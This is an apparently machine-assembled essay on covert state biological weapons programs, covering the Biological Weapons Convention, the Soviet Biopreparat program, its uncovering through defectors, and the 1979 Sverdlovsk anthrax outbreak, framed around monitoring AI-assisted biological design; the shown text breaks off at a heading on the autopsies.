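# Covert state biological weapons programs, how they were uncovered, and what that means for monitoring AI-assisted biological design

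## The ban on biological weapons and why breaches are hard to see

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins that someone spreads on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty, has banned them since 1975. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all signed it but ran covert programs, meaning weapons work that a state carries out in secret and denies. Much of that work took place in civilian institutes, vaccine plants and private companies. Outsiders learned of it through defectors, inspectors, accidents, trade records and courts. Intelligence agencies have also mistakenly described programs that did not exist.

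This history is relevant to AI. Models trained on biological data can now propose new proteins and genes, which a weapons program could misuse. Some officials and analysts hope that AI could also help find such programs.

### What the treaty forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of germ weapons in war but let states go on developing and stockpiling them. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Under the first of its fifteen articles, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article II obliges them to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use, Article III forbids them to help anyone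 else get such weapons, and Article IV requires each government to enforce the ban on its own territory. UNODA counts 189 member states; SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans any agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" ("prophylactic" means preventive, as a vaccine is), along with weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use. It doesn't list specific agents, and lawyers call its test based on purpose the general purpose criterion. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a state may lawfully keep some quantity of a dangerous microbe if it has a peaceful reason to.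 A public laboratory can grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but if the same staff grow the same strain in the same vessels for a weapon, their government is in breach, even though the work may look identical. Quantity is the most useful sign of a breach, because a state needs to explain why it holds far more than its vaccine makers could use.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) defines biological weapons by their purpose instead of listing agents, and a list would have gone out of date within years. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue that the definition still covers gene editing and pathogens designed with AI, since these too are biological agents and their purpose determines whether they are banned. But they also note that intent is very hard to prove and that governments can disagree about what counts as a weapon at all. For example, in 1996 Cuba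 accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the treaty did not cover insects.

Bijl and colleagues propose grading laboratories on things an auditor can observe, such as unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, missing safety committees, poor records and refusal of outside review. A low enough average grade could justify an investigation without proof of hostile intent. But poorer countries have fewer resources for safety and paperwork, so a low grade may reflect a small budget, a difficulty that Bijl and colleagues concede in part.

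### Consultation and complaint

Unlike the chemical and nuclear treaties, the BWC has no standing body that sends inspectors to sites. Negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. Members also lack agreed procedures for weighing evidence of a breach (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, 2026). A state that suspects another can invoke Article V, which commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem that arises under the treaty. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, and all members must cooperate if it does.

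Russia took a complaint through both stages in 2022. After invading Ukraine that February, it alleged that laboratories there were working on weapons with American support, and it asked for a formal meeting under Article V. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 member states that took part in Geneva in August and September. They met in private, without a broadcast or summary records. Russia asked its questions, and Ukraine and the United States answered over two days. Forty-two members gave statements, and the meeting closed without consensus on the outcome.

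Russia then went to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had invoked before. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022) reports that he also said the UN had neither a mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, and that the treaty gives no guidance on what sort of investigation the Council might open.

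Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Security Council members to investigate its complaint. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to pass, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains. The draft got two votes, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) gives the delegates' reasons. Mexico's delegate objected that a commission could not do the work in the 28 days allowed. Norway's delegate objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Ghana wanted a case that was compelling on its face before any inquiry began. China held that Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva and deserved a fair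 investigation.

Most of the delegates who spoke thought Russia had little or no evidence, so the vote is a poor guide to how the Council would treat a serious charge. But a permanent member could still veto an inquiry into one. All three states that voted no are permanent members, including the United States, which was the accused and could have blocked the inquiry alone even if the charge had been true. The Soviet Union held the same power throughout its own program. The arrangement also does little for an innocent state, because no standing body can examine the facts and clear it. Russia said after the vote that it still had questions.

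### Dual use

Nearly all the biological equipment, materials and knowledge that could help a weapons program are dual use, meaning they also serve peaceful purposes.

Microbes are harder to account for than nuclear material. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants in the world can make. Inspectors can weigh the material, compare the total with a plant's records and look for the radioactive traces that processing leaves behind. If a few kilograms are missing, both sides can argue about a specific shortfall. Most dangerous microbes, however, exist in nature, and they multiply, so counting the vials in a freezer today reveals little about how much a laboratory could have next month. The vessels used to grow microbes are also used to make vaccines and enzymes, and once cleaned, they may hold no lasting evidence of their earlier contents.

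Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, a US National Defense University study, that biology, unlike nuclear programs, has no short, well-defined set of items for export controls to cover. They added that almost every country now has some biotechnology and some biodefence, which is research on protection against biological attack. Biodefence is lawful, but it can require work with the same agents that a weapons program would choose. An analyst looking for suspicious work will therefore find a lot of biological activity, most of it innocent.

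### The kinds of signal

A signal here means an observable fact that is more likely if a weapons program exists than if it does not. A high fence around a laboratory is a weak signal, because ordinary laboratories that handle dangerous germs have fences too. A fact is a stronger signal when it fits poorly with the cover story, the peaceful purpose that a state gives for a site, a purchase or an event.

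People who worked in a program are one source of signals. They may defect, talk to a colleague abroad or testify in court, and they can explain the program's purpose, which a photograph can't show. They may also lie, or know only their own part of the program. Moodie and colleagues, who proposed eight indicators for monitoring countries from afar, also looked for subtler signs, such as a country training many more biologists than it has visible jobs for, or unusual patterns of collaboration.

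The size, security and containment level of a country's laboratories and factories can also be evidence. One indicator is the number of laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest grades of protection against escaping germs. Purchases leave records with sellers, shippers and customs officers that the buyer does not control. An order far larger than a country's hospitals or vaccine production would need is a reason to ask what it is for.

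A lack of publications can be a warning sign because scientists normally publish, so Moodie and colleagues compared the number of papers with the number of scientists. Money shows up in budgets, company accounts and ownership records, and their list includes how open a country's businesses are. The remaining indicators (a known chemical or nuclear weapons program, an advanced biotechnology industry, the manufacture of rare biological compounds) describe what a state could do or might be inclined to do. The industry indicator has surely become less useful since 2008, as biotechnology has spread.

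None of the eight covers accidents or outbreaks, which is a surprising gap. When germs escape from a secret site, people or animals nearby may fall ill, and doctors who know nothing of the program may record a disease not normally found in the area. But natural outbreaks are common and can also look unusual.

A single signal rarely establishes whether a state has a covert program. Suppose that 5 states in a group of 100 run such programs, and that some indicator appears in 80 percent of the guilty states and 20 percent of the innocent ones. It will flag 4 guilty states and 19 innocent ones, so a flagged state is still probably innocent. Of those 23, about 3 guilty and 4 innocent states will also show a second, unrelated signal of the same strength. The numbers are invented, but whenever programs are rare, even a fairly good indicator mostly flags innocent states, and confidence has to come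 from several independent signals. Several of the eight indicators are not independent of one another. A country with a strong biotechnology industry, for example, will tend to have more high-containment laboratories and make more unusual compounds, all for the same innocent reason. Moodie and colleagues wanted their list to help analysts decide where to look harder, and did not expect it to provide proof.

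A BWC member's failure to report on its biological activities is usually poor evidence of a weapons program. Members are asked to submit yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories, outbreaks and biodefence. According to Smith and colleagues, 35 of the 189 members had never submitted one by mid-2025, and only 60 had done so every year since 2020. The main causes seem to be small staffs and paperwork, with political resistance a lesser factor.

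### What an AI design tool does

An AI biological design tool is a model that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes. Developers train it on large collections of known sequences, sometimes with measurements of what the molecules do, and it learns which patterns tend to go with which shapes and functions. A user can enter a sequence and get a prediction, such as the shape a protein will fold into. With some tools, the user can instead specify a property and get candidate sequences that might have it. Drug and vaccine researchers use these tools in their ordinary work.

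A chatbot learns mostly from text and answers in text. It can explain a method or summarise a paper to someone with no laboratory experience. A design tool typically produces a string of letters or a set of coordinates, which is of little use to anyone without the training to judge it. The distinction is becoming less clear because chatbots can now operate other software for users, including design tools.

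A design proposed by an AI tool is still a guess until someone makes the DNA, produces the molecule or organism and tests whether it behaves as predicted. Many designs fail. This work takes staff, rooms, supplies and money, which leave signs that outsiders can detect. A better tool might reduce the number of failed attempts and so leave less to notice, but the work would still require a laboratory. The treaty applies to an agent designed on a computer as it does to any other. It is less clear whether a design file alone could count as "developing" a weapon. That would again depend on purpose, which is even harder to infer from a file than from a fermenter.

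### States and individuals

Much of the public worry about AI and biology concerns a lone person or small group. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. These safeguards are meant to withhold expertise from people who lack it.

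A state can employ specialists, build its own laboratories, pay for years of failure and use secrecy laws to punish anyone who talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, concludes that controls on materials or knowledge will probably do little to stop a government with that much money, and that it makes more sense to address governments' reasons for wanting biological weapons. That seems right, at least for prevention.

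State programs are easier to detect than terrorist ones in some ways and harder in others. Moodie and colleagues judged terrorists harder to identify than states, because a terrorist group has other aims and need not meet a military's standards of performance. A state program that tries to meet those standards needs many people over many years, and each of them is a possible witness. But the state controls the territory where the evidence is and can refuse entry, and the BWC gives nobody a standing right to demand it.

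The Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs all came to light despite this. The important questions in each case are what evidence exposed the program, how long outsiders took to believe it, and whether a state using AI design tools today would still produce the same kind of evidence.

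## The Soviet Union: a weapons program inside civilian institutes

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928, but the program that later violated the BWC was largely new. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved it at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the treaty, and it lasted until at least 1992. Western governments were suspicious for much of that time, but they had no senior witness from inside the program until 1989.

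Russia keeps its archives on the program closed. The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of about 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists, they interviewed about a dozen of the program's former scientists and dozens of other people. They also had Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. The book is a useful check on the memoirs of former weapons scientists, which are vivid but sometimes wrong.

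### The decrees and the ministries

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with excellent party connections, pushed for a new program as much as the army did. By the late 1960s the older program had stalled, and some commanders wanted to close it because they already had nuclear weapons. Soviet biology was also weak. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev favoured, had kept genetics out of laboratories and classrooms until 1964. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall much further behind the West, and he seems to have concluded that only the military would pay for it to catch up.

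According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the new biology was vital to national defence. He reportedly said that the leadership would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win over the leadership.

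A secret joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, launched the program in 1971. In 1972 the government set up a secret council to advise on and supervise the weapons work, under the Academy of Sciences, which ran much of the country's basic research. Another joint decree in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian association of institutes and factories that carried out the council's decisions. This sequence comes from *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), a comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi programs by an analyst who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists. According to Zilinskas, however, the 1971 decree ordered the creation of Biopreparat.

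Several ministries shared the work. The staff figures below are Smithson's.

| Body | Part in the program | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Just under 40 research institutes and plants, civilian in name | About 30,000 |
| Ministry of Defence | A dozen or so military institutes and an island test site; money and supervision for Biopreparat | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Six sites working on diseases of crops and livestock | About 10,000 |
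| Ministry of Health | About a dozen research and anti-plague institutes | No figure |
| Academy of Sciences | Five research institutes | No figure |

The army controlled the civilian part of the program as well as the military part. The General Staff's 15th Directorate paid for Biopreparat, supplied most of its people and coordinated its work with the military institutes. The Ministry of Trade secretly bought equipment and animals, the KGB guarded the sites and watched the workers, and the Ministry of Justice had special courts and lawyers for any legal matter involving them.

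According to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the state also kept at least seven or eight plants ready to start producing weapons if it expected a major war. A standby plant need not hold any weapons material in peacetime, so an inspector who found none would have learned little about what the plant was for.

### Cover stories and clearances

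Biopreparat's cover story was hard to disprove because part of it was true. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and in 1974 the government issued a separate decree to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Officials could present the new institutes as part of that effort. Many of the institutes made medicines and veterinary products and sold them at home and abroad. In lecture slides published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg puts the civilian share of the institutes' work at 15 percent.

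In principle, outsiders could have noticed that low share, because a large institute working mostly on weapons should produce fewer medicines than its staff, buildings and budget would suggest. But Soviet factories in general produced less than planned, and managers commonly falsified production records to hide it. An analyst who noticed a big plant with a small output could have explained it as an ordinary production shortfall.

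Inside the institutes, the KGB and the managers controlled what each person knew. Their cover story for the local population and most of the staff was that the institutes did civilian research. They told people who needed to know more that the work was secret because it was meant to defend the country against an American attack. Only staff with a special grade of access, the F clearance, officially learned that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, 30 out of 4,200 people had it. Smithson describes four levels of knowledge instead of three, because she separates scientists who had an overview of the weapons work from those who knew the details of particular projects.

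The cover story may not have fooled many of the staff. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, later remarked that only someone very naive could have failed to understand the program's purpose. Smithson's interviews also suggest that newcomers guessed it. They thought it odd that they could not discuss their work with scientists in the next laboratory, and they noticed the heavy security around nearby buildings. But they had signed promises of secrecy and feared what would happen if they spoke or tried to leave. Thousands of people therefore suspected what the program was for, but very few could have proved it to a foreign government.

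The secrecy extended to the top of the government. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev about the program in May 1990. Hoffman (2010) published the letter with other internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. He thinks the letter, which he describes as very selective, shows that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to the world. However, Leitenberg found proof in Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew an illegal program existed while he denied it to American and British leaders. Hoffman is more cautious and calls Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter unclear.

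### How large the program was

Smithson estimates that about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians worked at 40 to 50 sites. The number of sites is the firmer figure. Leitenberg gives the same range, and *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at nearly 50 civilian institutes and plants, plus five military sites.

The staff figure depends much more on one man, Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), who was first deputy chief of Biopreparat until he left for the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir. Smithson cites the memoir for nearly every part of her total, and it is her only source for the 10,000 people under the Ministry of Agriculture. Her other sources for the overall figure are two researchers who wrote after Alibek's debriefing, so they may not be independent of him. The figures for Biopreparat and the two ministries add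 up to 55,000, which leaves about 10,000 people for all the other bodies. Because so few of the staff had the F clearance, the total of 65,000 also includes people who did not know they were making weapons.

Alibek had seen much of the program himself and had run one of its largest factories, but the CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he exaggerated how much the Soviet Union produced, or could produce, each year. Western visitors later found very large capacity at some plants, including Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. This supports his account of the scale of the buildings and equipment, but not necessarily of output, since plants built for a future war may stand partly idle for years.

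Leitenberg and Zilinskas also corrected Alibek's claim that the Soviet Union had prepared the SS-18, one of its largest intercontinental missiles, to carry biological weapons. They concluded that it never completed or tested such a system. Leitenberg adds in the CISSM slides that Alibek had not mentioned the system in his debriefings, which makes his later claim harder to trust. Smithson still repeats it in 2025. Leitenberg also found that, although the genetic research that makes the memoirs alarming was real, the weapons in store in 1990 contained only older types of agent.

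Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history is also limited, because many of their witnesses came from the same institutes as the defectors. Biopreparat scientists learned about the army's side mainly from military colleagues, sometimes in relaxed moments. Even senior managers were not cleared to know about decisions on strategy. Leitenberg and Zilinskas therefore could not establish what the weapons were for or whom the generals meant to attack.

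### What Western intelligence believed

In 1969 the CIA thought Soviet commanders were sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable and civilians were so exposed to them. It believed the Soviet Union had research, defences and some ability to retaliate in kind, but expected political considerations to "weigh very heavily against" using such weapons first. President Richard Nixon drew on this assessment when he ended the American program that November.

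Smithson calls the estimate "far off the mark", which is fair for the decades that followed but less so for 1969. By her own account, Soviet military leaders had by then come to see biological weapons as less important, and Domaradskij said they considered ending the program. The CIA seems to have been roughly right about these leaders' views. Within about two years, though, the estimate was badly out of date, and the United States had no source who could report the change.

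Overhead photographs were little help in identifying Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, the Soviet Union's main open-air test site for biological weapons. German intelligence had identified it during the Second World War, and overhead photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security that fitted a military site. In a 1965 report, US intelligence analysts still declined to classify it as a biological test site because the test areas looked small and poorly defined next to American ones, the airstrip was basic, and people lived on an island three miles away. The analysts expected a Soviet test site to look like an American one. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still called the island only a "candidate".

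Factories were even harder to identify. An analyst could pick out the bunkers at Stepnogorsk, but could not tell from the outside what the other buildings contained. The analyst would also have needed a reason to look there, in a country of more than eight million square miles.

American estimates improved in the 1980s. Analysts linked at least seven military sites to the program and worked out that the secret council under the Academy of Sciences was overseeing it. They inferred from reviews of Soviet scientific literature that other ministries might be involved, and they agreed that Soviet scientists were trying to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Much of this was correct, but many officials did not believe it. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence too often.

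British analysts had similar trouble. Christopher Davis, who worked on biological weapons for the Defence Intelligence Staff, told Frontline in a television interview (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that by the mid to late 1980s he and his colleagues were convinced that a large secret program existed. One reason was an unexplained anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", but lacked detail and, above all, proof that the work ended in weapons. Academics criticised them, and governments hesitated to make such a serious accusation without being sure.

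In his testimony to Congress, *The Elephant in the Room*, Davis (2014) blames what he calls "Nuclear Blindness". He argues that almost everyone in Western diplomacy, intelligence and defence thought that only nuclear weapons threatened their countries, and that having them was an answer to every danger. On that view, a state with thousands of nuclear warheads would have no use for biological weapons. Davis was one of the analysts whom others doubted, so he has a reason to blame their assumptions. But Smithson describes the same belief among British and American officials, and it would explain why they demanded so much evidence.

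MacEachin's complaint still has merit. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who compared the declassified reports with their interviews, judged the American intelligence of the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that of the 1980s only somewhat better. The alarm was correct, but the evidence for it was so weak that an official in 1985 had no good way to tell it from a false one.

### Pasechnik, Alibek and Popov

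Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Davis and others questioned him over several months. Davis remembers his heart sinking when he read the first short report, because it showed that part of the program was strategic, meaning it could decide the outcome of a war. Pasechnik described a large and expensive network across the Soviet Union that had operated since the early 1970s. Because he had run part of it, he could explain what the buildings were for.

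British and American officials now had enough evidence to confront Moscow, and their ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest in May 1990. The Soviet government denied everything. Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the arms industry wrote the reply, and Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". In his memoir, Alibek also calls the reply a lie from beginning to end. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in early 1992 that the program had existed, more than two years after Pasechnik defected.

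When Alibek defected later in 1992, the program's existence was already no longer in question. Pasechnik had known his own institute well, but Alibek had helped run all of Biopreparat and could describe how research, production and war planning fitted together. The Independent reported that the CIA spent a year debriefing him.

By Alibek's own account, his debriefing began badly. The first intelligence officers wanted to count things and showed little interest in the advanced research he was trying to describe. A senior scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute dismissed some of it as "sheer fantasy". The Americans could not see why any army would want to make an already deadly germ more dangerous. They began to accept what he told them only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* identifies the veteran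 as Bill Patrick, whom the government brought in to question Alibek. Patrick had worked on such weapons and could judge which of Alibek's statements were plausible.

Sergei Popov, another scientist from the program, said that US intelligence officials did not question him until eight years after he arrived in America. Even then, they mainly wanted to know whether four former Soviet institutes might be passing weapons or knowledge to other countries, and they hardly asked about his own past work.

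These stories come from the defectors themselves. Some of the debriefers' doubt was reasonable, because Alibek did overstate production. But doubt should have led them to ask more questions, and almost nobody asked Popov any. American officials in the 1990s were worried that unemployed Soviet scientists would sell their skills abroad, and many people believed that Russia had already admitted to the program and shut it down. That worry and that belief would both have made a defector's past work seem less urgent than his former colleagues' plans. Smithson concludes that intelligence agencies need technical experts at debriefings from the start.

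Zilinskas pointed out in an earlier article that the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek, and the scientists who later spoke in Russia, described only the nominally civilian part of the program. No comparable witness has come from the Ministry of Defence's part, which he considered larger and more important.

### Silence in the journals

Moodie and colleagues suggested that a shortage of scientific papers could be a warning sign. The idea is attractive because anyone with a library can check it, without spies or satellites. Popov applied it to post-Soviet Russia. He noted that his former colleagues had published only a few "lousy, lousy papers" and took this as a sign that the old secrecy rules had returned.

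The Soviet record gives limited support to the idea that an absence of published papers can reveal a weapons program. Reviews of the scientific literature helped American analysts in the 1980s see that the Soviet program reached beyond the army. But those reviews relied at least partly on papers that Soviet scientists did publish, so they are better evidence for reading a country's journals closely than for drawing conclusions from missing papers.

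Silence was also common in the Soviet Union for other reasons. Censors checked everything before publication and had staff inside the Academy of Sciences. Whole fields of research were secret, and many institutes had only a post office box number for an address. Lysenko had held back a generation of Soviet biologists, so a biologist with few good papers might have been badly trained or equipped. If silence was nearly as likely without a weapons program as with one, an analyst could learn very little from it. The same silence would be much more informative in a country where most biologists publish freely.

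The method can also miss the most important people. Ovchinnikov, who did the most to start the program, had an excellent publication record and many contacts in the West, so a search for scientists who had stopped publishing would have missed him.

Alibek argued that Russian papers from the 1990s, including some on anthrax, showed that weapons-related research was continuing. Popov drew much the same conclusion from a shortage of papers. Either may have been right in this case, but if an analyst counts both publication and silence as evidence of a program, no publication record could count against one. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand what a normal record would look like, for example by tracking named scientists and checking whether any who published regularly stopped when they moved to a new institute. Such a change would justify a closer look at the institute, though it could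 not show what the work was for.

### Did an American deception encourage the program?

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. After Nixon ended the American biological program in November 1969, the operation sent messages claiming that the program was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

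Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and specialist on the Soviet Union, argued that the trick had backfired. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) linked the false messages to the growth of the Soviet program. If Soviet leaders believed the United States was cheating, they had a reason to cheat as well.

The timing fits, since the messages ended only months before the Central Committee's decision. Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. When the Soviet health minister visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the weapons institutes, without offering proof, that the United States was still making biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the Soviet program, probably used such claims to win over sceptical colleagues. Soviet military intelligence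 often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons, and a false report from a trusted agent would have helped them do the same.

In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake." According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they wrote that it may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax program. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the deception enlarged one project within a program that the leadership would have approved anyway.

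Leitenberg had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior managers of the weapons program, and none of them had heard of the deception. He also found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers. But those papers begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, when officials had little reason to discuss an old intelligence report. Soviet secrecy also kept most officials from knowing what a spy in America had reported, so the informants' ignorance does not show that the few people who made the decision in 1971 did not know.

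Other facts count more heavily against Garthoff. In an index to closed Soviet files, he himself found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match an American chemical and biological program. So the leadership was already using the American program as a justification when it was real, before Nixon cancelled it. False messages are also not needed to explain the decision, since Ovchinnikov wanted research money and the Soviet Union had a chance to gain an advantage over a rival that had disarmed. And the Soviet program continued for two decades even though Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where the supposed secret work was going on.

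The deception probably did not cause the Soviet Union to break the treaty, though it may have given the program's supporters a useful argument. The 1971 decree and the papers prepared for it could show whether anyone relied on the false reports, but Russia still keeps them secret.

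## Sverdlovsk, 1979: an accident and its false explanation

The anthrax outbreak that helped convince Christopher Davis and his colleagues took place in Sverdlovsk (now Ekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. At least 66 people died there in April and May 1979.

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it by handling a sick animal, eating its meat or breathing in spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on infected meat, while American officials blamed spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the south of the city. The Americans were right about the source, but outside scientists could not confirm it until the 1990s.

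### The spring of 1979

Investigators later dated the escape of spores to Monday 2 April. People who had worked in the Soviet program said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter on a vent, according to Robert Wampler and Thomas Blanton's collection of declassified papers, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (National Security Archive, 2001). The first patients fell ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax a week later.

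From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to Hospital 40. The city buried the dead in a single part of a cemetery, in coffins with chlorinated lime. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave their families antibiotics and disinfected their kitchens. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about 80 percent of them received at least one dose. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and guards at road checkpoints confiscated and burned it. These measures were all consistent with an outbreak spread by meat, but fire brigades also washed the trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most patients lived, which would have done little to stop people getting sick from meat.

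### The meat account

In mid-March 1980, American diplomats asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry about the outbreak. The ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock, and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. That May, two prominent Moscow doctors published an article blaming contaminated animal feed. They did not say how many people had fallen ill or mention any deaths.

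The Soviet account became much more detailed later in the 1980s. The fullest summary is *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, met the Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and arranged for some of them to lecture in the United States in April 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said that all 64 people who died had the intestinal form.

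The doctors traced the outbreak to a single 29-ton lot of bone meal, a feed supplement, from a plant in the nearby town of Aramil. Workers there had kept no record of sterilisation times and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. The bone meal went on sale on 25 March, and the first animal fell ill four days later. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory. The doctors said meat from an infected carcass had gone on sale there on 8 April.

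### What American intelligence had

In October 1979 a Soviet émigré told the CIA that an accident at a germ warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people. The agency judged the evidence too weak to show a breach of the treaty. In January 1980 *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, printed an anonymous report of an explosion and about a thousand deaths. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

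By March 1980 the intelligence agencies had reached a joint view, later published as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. They concluded that an accident at Compound 19 had caused an outbreak of "probably pulmonary anthrax" (anthrax of the lungs). They also inferred from the number of victims that the site had held more of the agent than any peaceful purpose could justify, which Article I of the BWC prohibits. The declassified copy conceals the human sources' identities, but according to Wampler and Blanton most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors.

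The State Department dissented on one point. It accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing them.

One of the agencies' arguments was weak. They found it suspicious that Soviet officials had said nothing in public, claiming that the Soviet Union usually announced natural epidemics. But Meselson pointed out that the government had withheld even ordinary health statistics for years.

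### Why scientists disagreed

The CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence in 1980, and he came away sceptical, partly because the agency's theory did not match its sources. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, and analysts expected inhaled anthrax to kill much sooner, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud of spores. But the sources had not described any intestinal anthrax, and Meselson took this as a reason to doubt them. He also knew of an American exchange scientist who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time and had noticed nothing unusual.

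The Soviet story also had precedents. A Soviet publication had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks in the Sverdlovsk region between 1956 and 1968. In Yaroslavl, 27 people had died in 1927 of what doctors diagnosed as intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage. Contaminated bone meal had infected hundreds of pigs in and around Ohio in 1952. The symptoms of inhaled and swallowed anthrax are hard to tell apart in a living patient, and the Soviet doctors showed autopsy photographs of badly damaged intestines. Meselson had helped discredit another American charge from the same years, that Soviet allies were using toxins in Southeast Asia. Other scientists thought spores might have escaped but pointed out that they could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows.

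American officials were not persuaded. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo to the CIA's deputy director, Einsel (1988) conceded that the Soviet account was plausible but found its statistics surprising. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families usually share meat, so he thought this looked more like an accident affecting people at work. He added that the whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year. The Soviet doctors said few children fell ill because meat was scarce and families kept it for the adult doing the heaviest labour, while schools served only inspected meat.

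That answer is possible, but it was an extra assumption that the account needed to hold up. Meselson could reasonably call the Soviet story plausible in 1988, but he went too far when he wrote that more Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". Pyotr Burgasov, the senior doctor among his informants, had run the response as a deputy health minister, so he had worked for the government under suspicion. When Meselson's group asked him what the military site was for, he told them to ask the Defence Ministry.

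### The autopsies

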